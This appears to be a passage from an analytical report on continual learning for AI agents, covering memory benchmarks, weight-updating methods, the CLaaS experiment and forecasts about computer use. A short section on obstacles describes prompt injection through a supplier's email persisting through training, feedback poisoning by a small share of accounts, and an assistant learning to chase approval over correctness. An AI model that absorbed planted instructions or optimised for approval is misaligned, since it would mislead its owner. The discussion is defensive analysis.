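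In October, *SCLATE*, a larger comparison from Apple (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), tested ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models, using seven benchmarks. Adding a memory system didn't reliably beat the memory already built into the harness, and models differed widely in how well they used the same memory system. For the bakery's owner, choosing a model that uses its notes well may matter more than buying a separate memory product.

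Better memory designs may still help. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), a model wrote and tested its own memory systems for four game environments. The best one raised the average success rate by 12.8% compared with using no memory and beat every design made by people. However, games allow thousands of trials in which failure does no harm, and a small business can't test memory designs that way on real work such as its tax returns.

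### When past experience doesn't help

Every sequence in Continual Learning Bench has something useful to carry forward to later tasks. An office assistant's earlier work is less consistently useful; for example, last week's wedding-cake order may have no bearing on today's invoice.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), also published in June, tested this difference directly. The researchers built "controlled" streams of tasks, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with "naive" streams that don't guarantee any such connection. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning. The researchers also built MemProbe, a memory system that stores past interactions, insights and skills after filtering out unreliable experiences.

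The controlled streams showed clear differences in how well memory designs helped agents learn, but the naive streams mostly did not. A benchmark of unrelated tasks could therefore make a good memory system look useless. On naive streams and separate test tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. Continual Learning Bench shows similar losses, such as with the notepad in poker. AgentCL compares memory designs and varies whether reuse is possible, while Continual Learning Bench also compares memory designs with keeping the whole history.

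Other tests cover more varied tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains with 100 connected subtasks each, and finds that working through them in order generally helps, though how much varies widely between models and domains. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work, with assignments from 89 professional roles and 19 imitation applications, but each of its sequences has only five levels.

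### Learning over months

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor AgentCL shows whether a correction still works a year later. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker. At 20,000 tokens a day, a year of the bakery's work would come to about 5 million tokens, enough to fill five context windows. The assistant would therefore have to rely on summaries, searches and files, which performed less consistently than plain context in the tests.

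Asawa raised the same question in his talk. People keep learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks, and he didn't know whether plain context would still do well over that many. Apple's software could make longer tests more practical because it runs a simulated month in hours by skipping the idle time. Asawa expects methods that change the weights to matter most in the long run, but neither benchmark has tested them yet.

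Continual Learning Bench also leaves out personal preferences. A program can check the answer to a database question, but the bakery's owner has to judge whether an email sounds like her. Asawa said that language models are poor at simulating users, which makes this kind of learning hard to test automatically.

Snorkel AI is working on a human baseline for some of the tasks, but none is available yet. The best system, with a gain of 25%, missed most of the possible improvement, but without a baseline it is unclear how much of it a new employee would have achieved.

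## Learning by updating the model's weights since late 2024

A lesson stored in the weights would be available to the bakery's assistant in every session, without the search that a saved note may need. Since late 2024, some researchers have built networks in which selected weights change during use. Others have kept the ordinary transformer and looked for training methods that preserve more of what it has already learned.

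### Titans: a memory that changes as it reads

Google researchers first published *Titans* in December 2024, a design that attaches a small neural network, called the memory, to a language model (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). During use, the memory's weights change as the model reads, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

For each token, the model computes a key and a value, which work roughly like a label and the content filed under it. The memory M tries to produce the value v from the key k, and its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖². The software then computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which shows how the error would respond to a change in each of the memory's weights. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the "surprise", because it is large when the token differs from what the memory expected. The memory then changes as follows:

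M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

Here θ sets how strongly a new surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes all three from the input text, and it learns how to do this in pre-training.

Suppose the memory has a single weight, m = 0, and receives a token whose key and value are both 1. With θ = 0.25 and no carry-over or fading, the gradient is −2 and m rises to 0.5. The same token is less surprising each time it repeats, so the weight changes less. The second time, the gradient is −1 and m rises to 0.75, and the third time m rises to 0.875.

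The carry-over term is there because an important passage often continues after its surprising opening. If the owner writes "December is different" and then gives her reasons, the reasons may contain nothing unexpected. With η = 0.5, the model repeats half of the previous weight change even when the next token is unsurprising. But this reinforces the opening more than it records the reasons.

Fading makes room for new material. If α averaged one in 10,000 per token, about 14% of what the memory held in the morning would remain after a working day of 20,000 tokens. The model can set α close to zero to preserve what the memory holds.

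One version of Titans splits a long text into segments. It queries the memory with the current segment, places the result beside that segment for the main model to read, and then updates the memory.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 170 million to 760 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The largest averaged 52.5% on eight standard language tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size and 51.4% for the best rival design. In a harder version of a test that hides one item in about 16,000 tokens of text, Titans found the item 95.2% of the time, while three rival designs never did. None of those three was an ordinary transformer, which has access to the full text. Removing fading from the memory module cut accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%.

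Other researchers had trouble checking these results. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

For continual learning, the larger problem is that the memory normally resets with each new text. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design of the same type, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training" because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. An operator could save the memory's weights and reload them later, but the Titans tests measured performance within a text, not across sessions. Titans therefore doesn't yet meet the condition that an update outlasts the session, even though some of its weights change.

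### Nested Learning: fast and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with model parts that update at different speeds. The paper describes an ordinary transformer as a combination of two extremes. The attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the weights that store general knowledge never change after pre-training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones.

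Their alternative replaces one block of stored knowledge with a chain of blocks, each with its own schedule. A block with schedule C collects its errors over C tokens and then changes its weights once:

θ ← θ − Σ η ∇ℓ, summed over the last C tokens

In the bakery example, one block might update every 1,000 tokens, another every 20,000 (once a working day), and a third every 400,000 (about once a month). The first would adapt to the current batch of invoices and soon lose the details, while the third would change slowly and keep what recurs.

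This should limit forgetting because a slower block may still hold what a faster block has overwritten. In some versions of the design, training also links the blocks' starting weights, so the fast block can recover lost knowledge from the slow one. Each step updates only the blocks scheduled for it, which limits computation.

The arrangement delays overwriting but doesn't prevent it, because the slow block eventually changes too. It may also work better for recurring patterns than for single corrections. The owner's exception for December might take up 40 of the 400,000 tokens in a month, so it will have little influence on the monthly update unless those tokens produce unusually large errors.

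Behrouz and colleagues used these ideas to build a model called Hope, which combines the chain of blocks with a version of Titans that also learns how to modify itself. They tested it on learning a new language, adding new categories to a classifier, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts. According to Transformer, Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights and outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. The roboticist Chris Paxton said it still seemed far from use on anything beyond "toy tasks".

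Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, denied that Nested Learning was a breakthrough. He told Transformer that the idea already existed and that the researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still prepare the training data and design the rules for which parts of the model to update. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without losing old knowledge.

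His objection applies to the published tests, which supply the material to be learned and measure how well the model retains it. At the bakery, nobody will tell the model which sentence in an email should become a rule. Ali Behrouz was also cautious when an investor asked how far the work went towards continual learning. He replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

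Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the training method makes a large difference even when the network stays the same. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on its own answers after they are scored. The experiments used a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights, trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool, and a robot-control model trained to pick up a can.

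Models forget more the harder they are trained, whatever the method, so researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Models trained with RL kept almost the same scores on unrelated tests as they improved on the new task, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot substantially, most of all in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers:

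KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln[new(y) / old(y)]

Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and that A and B are both correct. The smallest change that makes the model always correct is to drop C and keep A and B in their old proportions, so that it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The new model's divergence from the original is 0.69. If every example answer in the fine-tuning data happens to be B, supervised training pushes the model towards giving B every time, which is also always correct but has a divergence of 2.30.

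RL tends to stay closer because it can only strengthen answers that the model already produces. In this example, the model writes A four times as often as B, so A gets most of the reinforcement. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain, even if they are very different from its own answers.

A small experiment tested this explanation by training a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Forgetting closely followed the divergence under every training method used, and a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The researchers computed the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. They then chose the example labels that changed the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that RL's advantage comes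 from the answers a model trains on and not from RL as such.

The relationship was looser in the language models, where the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. A study by Lai and colleagues, published around the same time, also found that RL forgets less, but attributed this to RL's use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation separately and found that a version of RL without negative examples still forgot less.

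The finding is useful because a developer can measure the divergence on the new task without any of the old training data. But RL requires a score for each answer, and much of the bakery's work has none. The owner can more easily show the assistant how she split the van's costs last year than write a program to grade the split.

### Self-distillation: a model as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combined learning from demonstrations with the reduced forgetting seen in RL. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output of a teacher model. Here both are the same model, but only the teacher sees a demonstration.

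Suppose the assistant has to enter a diesel receipt. The student is given only the receipt and starts to write "Count this cost as". Its most likely next words are "100% business". The teacher is given the same receipt and unfinished sentence, plus the owner's worked example, so "70% business" is by far its most likely continuation. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every point in the student's answer. After enough training, the student should write "70% business" without the example.

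If x is the request and c the demonstration, the training reduces

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where π gives the probability of each possible answer. (In practice, reversing the order of the two models worked slightly better.) Dherin and colleagues had shown that context acts like a temporary change to the weights. Self-distillation in effect makes a similar change permanent.

The student learns from its own attempts, as in RL, so training also corrects its mistakes. The teacher has to improve too. A teacher with frozen weights fell behind the student, and using an exact copy of the student as the teacher made training unstable, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a slowly moving average of the student's weights.

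They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on each of three tasks, then retested it on six general benchmarks. "Repair" in the table refers to a second round of training intended to restore lost abilities.

| Training | Chemistry: new task | Chemistry: old abilities | Tool use: new task | Tool use: old abilities | Medicine: new task | Medicine: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
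| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning and repair | 66.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

After the chemistry training, the model's scores on its old abilities had fallen by 12.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by only one point with self-distillation. The model also learned each new task better with self-distillation. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but ordinary fine-tuning lost them once the next task began.

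Self-distillation on chemistry caused one sizeable loss, lowering the score on an instruction-following test from 74.3% to 66.8%. The loss is less visible in the average because a gain in programming partly offset it. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, lowering the score to 35.3%. Even the smaller drop matters for an office assistant, which has to follow instructions reliably.

In a second experiment, the model learned facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. With self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model without this training that could read the right article scored 91% and 100%, so for plain facts, reliably finding the right document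 worked at least as well as changing the weights.

The training also used far more material than a small business would supply, since the owner would explain the van rule once or twice. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 questions about each article and trained the model on the resulting set up to four times.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from an example in its context. On chemistry, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. If the trend continues, the largest models would gain the most, but the experiment didn't test models above 14 billion. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

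The method had some odd side effects. For example, the student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because it had copied the teacher. The method also worked poorly for larger changes in behaviour, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning when it normally didn't.

Later work treats the balance between learning and forgetting as unsolved. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method moves the student all the way towards the teacher, which favours new learning as much as possible, and proposes a target that can lie between student and teacher. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning on a single task. The experiments did show a difference of four to seven points, so the theory's assumptions may omit something that matters in practice.

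### Learning on the job: the CLaaS experiment

Those experiments had a fixed set of demonstrations and a clear end to training. A deployed assistant meets each situation once and has to keep working while it learns. In *CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"), published in June 2026, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues built and tested a system for this setting.

The agent answers requests through an ordinary chat interface. The system stores each conversation and its score in a buffer, and a second process uses them to train a low-rank adapter in the background. When a new adapter is ready, the system loads it into the model that is answering requests. The system can train on each conversation more than once, but it removes the conversation from the buffer after a limited number of updates.

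In the test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. At the start, the attacks cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. Fallah and colleagues ran 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and retested Qwen3-8B on every group as training went on.

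| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (points) | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| RL with self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

Forgetting is the average drop from a group's best score to its final score. Self-distillation had about three times the final success rate of in-context learning and less than half the forgetting. It did this with only 100 scenarios, much closer to what one business could provide than the thousands of examples used in most fine-tuning.

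In-context learning is a weak baseline here, since it scored slightly below a model that had learned nothing. Better examples or a good notes file might have narrowed the gap. The forgetting figure covers only earlier groups of the same task, so it doesn't show whether the model lost unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. A program also scored every conversation automatically, and an office assistant can rarely count on that kind of feedback.

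With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the limit on how many updates could reuse each conversation rose to 25, but became unstable beyond that. The self-distillation method remained stable at a limit of 50. Fallah and colleagues call their system a prototype and plan to test it on more kinds of work and with other models.

### One shared model or one for each user

A commercial product can also learn from its users as a group without adapting to each one. In September 2025, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described doing this with Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor retrained Tab with RL on whether users accepted its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions of it several times a day.

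Cursor illustrated the scoring with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

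In this case the weights do keep changing after release, but every user gets the same weights. A programmer who dislikes one of the model's habits will see it disappear only if enough other users reject it too. The bakery's van rule would be one signal among hundreds of millions. Retraining a shared model every day, or every two hours, makes it better at meeting the needs its users share.

To learn separately for each customer, a system has to store something for each one, such as a notes file, an adapter or a full copy of the weights. CLaaS trains an adapter and could in principle keep one per customer, though Fallah and colleagues didn't test it with many customers at once.

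Transformer offers social media feeds as another partial example, because they adjust to each user's interests in real time. But feeds that learn from clicks favour what people click on, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. An assistant that learned from its owner's approval could similarly become better at getting approval than at preparing a correct tax return.

### Sutton and LeCun on learning for life

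Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the plasticity study by Dohare and colleagues, wants to eliminate the separate training phase. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they also have no goal beyond that prediction, so in ordinary use they get no signal about whether an action turned out well.

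Sutton also argues that the world is too large for developers to teach a model everything in advance, because each job has its own details and each person has their own preferences. He concludes that an agent should keep learning from the results of its actions, and the rewards they bring, for as long as it runs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver proposed that agents learn from long streams of such experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the world instead of a person's opinion of each answer.

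The bakery supports Sutton's point about details, since pre-training could not teach a model how this family uses its van. His rejection of learning from text is harder to reconcile with the experiments, because self-distillation worked only in models that pre-training had already made good at following examples, and it worked better in larger ones. Patel similarly replied to Sutton that imitation and learning from experience complement each other.

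*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design that includes both kinds of learning. The design draws on how people and animals learn. It has a System A that learns by observation, a System B that learns by acting, and a System M that switches between them using signals the machine generates itself. At the bakery, System A might study past tax returns and System B might try out the flour supplier's website. System M would switch from A to B when reading was no longer enough.

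System M, so far only a proposal, addresses Bing Liu's complaint that people still choose what a model learns and when. The difficult part is producing signals that guide those choices well.

### Obstacles beyond forgetting

A model that forgot nothing would also keep bad lessons, so the first difficulty is deciding which experience to trust. If the owner approves a return that contains an error, the assistant gets the same signal as for a correct one. If she enters the van at 100% in December, she may be applying her exception or making a mistake. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations and left noisy examples and ordinary user conversations to future work. Their teacher follows whatever example it receives, so a wrong example would make it confidently teach the wrong rule.

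Attackers will plant some of the bad lessons deliberately. If an agent's weights are fixed, an instruction hidden in a supplier's email can mislead it for one session. If the agent trains on that session, the instruction may affect its behaviour for months after someone has deleted the email. In the CLaaS test, the attacker could influence the conversation but not the score, which came from a separate checker. Where feedback comes from customers, an attacker can supply feedback too.

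Even when a system has many honest users, an attacker can provide most of the feedback on a subject few of them ask about. Suppose the attacker controls 500 of a million accounts, or 0.05%. If only 50 genuine customers ever ask about import duty on flour, the attacker can provide 91% of the feedback on that subject.

Privacy is also harder to protect in weights than in notes. The owner can find a customer's address in a notes file and delete it, but weights have no separate entry for the address. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that language models memorise some of their training data and that this raises privacy concerns. With a separate adapter, the supplier could restore a version from before the address appeared, but the assistant would also lose everything it had learned since.

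Separate weights cost money to store, train and run. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Adapters are much smaller, and Transformer compares the size of one to that of a short phone video. However, Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the model's weights, so their results don't show how well self-distillation works with an adapter.

Training may cost more than storage. The CLaaS experiment used two high-end Nvidia chips, one to answer requests and one to train the model. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, keeping the training chip available all month would cost about $1,460, far more than a small bakery would pay for an assistant. If 100 businesses shared the chip, each would pay about $15 a month, provided they didn't all need it at once.

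Frequent updates also complicate safety testing, which assumes that the tested model is the one in use. Yejin Choi's warning that earlier tests may stop being valid applies more strongly the more often a model changes. If a full set of tests takes a week and the developer releases a new version every two hours, it will have released 84 versions by the time the first results arrive. If each of 100,000 customers has a separate adapter, even an automatic test costing $1 per adapter would cost $100,000 per run.

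A developer could run a short test on every update and a full one less often. The divergence measure from *RL's Razor* might be an easy way to flag possible problems, since it needs no old data, but researchers have linked it to average scores on general benchmarks, not to safety. An average can also hide a large loss in one skill. In the chemistry result, the overall score fell by one point while the score for following instructions fell by 7.5 points.

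Faults are also harder to trace when several parts of a system learn at once. Bing Liu told Transformer that "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". The fault might lie in the original model, a fast block, a slow block or a single misleading earlier conversation.

### What developers had released by December 2026

By December 2026, no leading developer had announced the release of a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights from each user's work. Transformer reported in January that released models still had frozen weights. Products available that year, such as Dots and Claude, had memory features, but according to their makers' descriptions, these store information outside the model.

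The weight-updating systems with published results were far smaller than those products. Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, the largest model in the self-distillation experiments had 14 billion, and CLaaS used a model with 8 billion. Developers may have tested larger systems privately. They can also train a later version of a model on conversations with users, as Cursor does several times a day for its narrower task. But the bakery would then have to wait for the next release, and it would share that model with every other user.

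## Forecasts of when each would arrive, and why they diverge

Forecasts made in 2025 for the arrival of continual learning and computer use range from 2026 to about 2035. Forecasters differed partly because they disagreed about the pace of research and partly because they used the same words for different achievements. The earliest deadline was in May 2026, and several more fell at the end of that year.

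### What the forecasters predicted

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional AI company. In January 2027, the company starts retraining its best model every day.

In May 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made shorter-range predictions in an interview with Patel. A month later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel gave two dates he would bet on at even odds, and Kokotajlo replied with his own date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate in October. In December, Douglas made the prediction about continual learning that Transformer later reported, while Patel expected only a partial version within a year.

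| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, May 2025 | Add three effects to a photo in Photoshop, and book flights: "Totally" | May 2026 |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Reliably handle receipts and company expense reports: "Absolutely" | End of 2026 |
| Douglas and Bricken, in Patel's summary | "reliable computer use agents by the end of next year" | End of 2026 |
| Douglas, December 2025 | "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
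| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context prove "plenty good enough" for continual learning | "within the year" |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | "Every day, the weights get updated to the latest version" | January 2027 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI can do "taxes end-to-end for my small business" | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Continual or online learning: "I'm at 50% by end of 2028" | End of 2028 |
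| Patel, June 2025 | "AI learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | "about a decade to work through all of those issues", including both abilities | About 2035 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning after "another 5 to 10 years of further progress" | About 2031 to 2036 |

The dates are different kinds of estimates. Patel and Kokotajlo gave medians, so each thought the true date was as likely to be later than his estimate as earlier. Karpathy gave a round number. *AI 2027* roughly follows its authors' median path, but they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

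Patel's summary also overstates what Douglas and Bricken said. In the interview, Douglas did not expect a model to do Patel's taxes by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust", though he thought it could click through tax software. When he said "Absolutely" for the end of 2026, he was talking about receipts and expense reports. For the whole tax job, he said "if someone cares about it", meaning if a developer trained a model to interpret the tax code. Earlier in the conversation, Patel had objected that an answer with this condition was not a real prediction.

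### Grading the forecasts for 2026

| Forecast | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop and flights | Probably met, since the best agents could do most short desktop tasks | Missed, because agents still made booking errors |
| Expense reports | Partly met, since an agent could file a mostly correct claim | Missed, because agents weren't reliable |
| The whole tax job | No verdict, if no developer tried | Missed on public evidence |
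| Continual learning solved | Met for some programmers, whose agents consult earlier projects | Missed |
| Notes and context good enough | Met for the same programmers | Missed, because researchers still disagreed |

The verdict on expense reports depends on the word "reliably". By late November, Claude Opus 5 had completed 44.3% of the long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, which include an expense claim. An agent that finishes fewer than half of such jobs can save time, but an accountant couldn't leave it unsupervised. As for flights, one agent in the *OS-Omni* tests that month booked the same trip twice.

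Douglas also predicted that by the end of 2026 models would be able to identify when to raise a doubtful item with the user, though he expected this to be somewhat tricky. He was at least partly right. In the visa task in *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 detected that a certificate didn't cover the fees and asked for a new one.

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, tested similar predictions with more precise tasks. In January its author gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and replies, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. When she reviewed the forecasts on 13 August, AI was clearly far from being able to organise the wedding. The party was harder to judge, because every component seemed to exist but she knew of no documented case. Two AI models that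 helped her grade the forecasts gave different answers about the party. One answered that an AI had probably organised one, but that nobody had published the result.

Overall, progress across her categories was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics only roughly on schedule. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

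A strict grader would require continual learning to meet the three conditions of lasting updates, efficient learning and little forgetting. Notes files provide lasting updates, but the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and no leading developer had released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights for each user. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as a future ability. Patel doesn't count files that a model writes between sessions as continual learning, so he was unlikely to reach the same verdict as Mowshowitz.

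Patel's own prediction that a developer would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026 has the same problem. Many products added memory features, but that would have been easy to predict.

*AI 2027* did well on its nearest-term forecasts. It predicted that the computer-using assistants of mid-2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and would struggle to attract widespread use. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September. The review used OSWorld-Verified instead of the original OSWorld benchmark cited in the scenario, and argued that the two were interchangeable.

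Its January 2027 forecast will be harder to grade. A company that retrained one central model every day would satisfy the wording, but the bakery's assistant still might not learn the van rule. In the scenario, AI isn't rapidly closing the gap with human learning efficiency until October 2027. Readers had already disagreed about an earlier passage, which says developers of late 2025 "frequently" update their models. One commenter on the AI Futures Project blog graded that passage a B or B minus because he had taken "frequently" to mean something like daily or weekly retraining.

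### Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress on computer use

In June 2025, Patel gave three reasons for betting against reliable agents by the end of 2026. The first was that an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether a trial succeeded, and processing screenshots adds to the compute required.

Time is a weak constraint because a developer can run trials in parallel. One simulated computer allows 12 two-hour attempts a day, and 1,000 allow 12,000. Cost is a more serious constraint. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on *OSWorld 2.0*, so 500 attempts at one task would cost $36,000 at list prices. Developers pay less than that to run their own models, but they need many thousands of tasks. Douglas had told Patel that the burden of images was "not that bad". Progress on long workflows during 2026 suggests that developers found the expense manageable.

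His second reason was the lack of data. Patel quoted the company Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. He conceded that training on text might already give a model a good idea of how screens work. Anthropic's account of its 2024 model supports that possibility, because the model's practice with a few simple programs carried over to others. Still, the leading agents did much worse on macOS and iOS than on Linux in November 2026. If the cause is a shortage of practice environments for Apple's systems, Patel was right that data would limit progress, although money could relieve the shortage one platform at a time.

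The third reason was that even simple ideas take years to engineer. Patel's example was the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the full version of o1 followed GPT-4 by 21 months. Computer use took about as long to pass a comparable milestone. Claude completed 22% of OSWorld in October 2024 and 83.5% of the revised edition 20 months later. That pace supports Patel's point about engineering, but it still took Claude past the human baseline before the end of 2026.

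None of this refutes his date for the tax job. He thought computer use in 2025 was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, and that an agent able to do a small business's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4. Those two models came out four years apart, which would suggest 2029. He chose 2028 because there was now more computing power and more researchers. He also expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 from agents that still couldn't finish a week-long project.

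Douglas instead thought agents were weak in 2025 because developers had put their effort elsewhere. He saw no fundamental difference between computer use and programming, except that computer-use tasks were slightly harder to score. Programming was more valuable at the time, and researchers liked working on skills they admired in each other, such as competition mathematics. Patel had wondered whether computer use might be more like language modelling in 2007, when Google researchers had already trained a simple model on two trillion tokens but the techniques that made such models useful were years away. Computer use has since improved rapidly, which fits Douglas's explanation better than Patel's comparison.

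### How far computer use lags behind programming

The trend in time horizons offers a more systematic way to forecast when AI could do the tax job. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine benchmarks, plus data on Tesla's self-driving software. For programming, mathematics and science questions, the horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

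METR's method assumes that an agent's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it used β = 0.6 from its software tasks. At that value, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

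Epoch AI observed that the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which take people a median of 112 seconds. If every task took that long, a 40% score would correspond to a horizon of about 70 seconds. The horizon METR measured on software tasks at the time was around 100 minutes, or 86 times longer. If horizons double every four months, an agent needs almost two years to close a 50-fold gap, which is why METR described computer use as about two years behind.

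The same assumptions give a date for a 40-hour tax return. Going from 70 seconds to 40 hours takes 11 doublings. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time and on how often the owner needs the agent to succeed:

| Doubling time | 50% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 7 months | End of 2031 | Late 2034 |

These dates cover almost the whole range from Patel's forecast of 2028 to Karpathy's forecast of a decade. Two people who agreed about every benchmark result could therefore give dates several years apart because one wanted an agent that usually succeeds and the other wanted one that rarely fails.

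The 2026 results fit the faster rows. By the same rough method, Opus 4.8's OSWorld score corresponds to a horizon of about 12 minutes, and its 20.6% on the longer workflows to about 20 minutes. Either figure implies that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since mid-2025. METR had not known whether a domain with such short horizons would catch up or stagnate, and computer use clearly didn't stagnate. But METR also warned that the method can be far off for horizons much longer or shorter than the benchmark's tasks, and a 40-hour job is 25 times as long as the median workflow in *OSWorld 2.0*.

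Progress could also be slower in other kinds of work. The distance Tesla's cars drove between failures doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, 11 doublings would take 18 years.

No such trend exists for continual learning. A time horizon measures work on one task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares it to what a new employee or outside contractor who doesn't know the organisation could do. A model with a 40-hour horizon could still begin each week with nothing it learned the week before.

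### Kokotajlo's argument from automated research

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Patel about taxes. In his reply, he predicted that a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers at the work of an AI company, would arrive in early 2028. He thought the tax job was about as difficult. He called continual learning their only serious disagreement.

He argued that a superhuman coder would speed up research on algorithms, leading to the full automation of AI research, which would speed up the research again. An advance that seems likely in 2032 at the usual pace could then arrive later in 2028. He expected the first version to be crude, with a new round of fine-tuning every week and then every day, before better methods replaced it.

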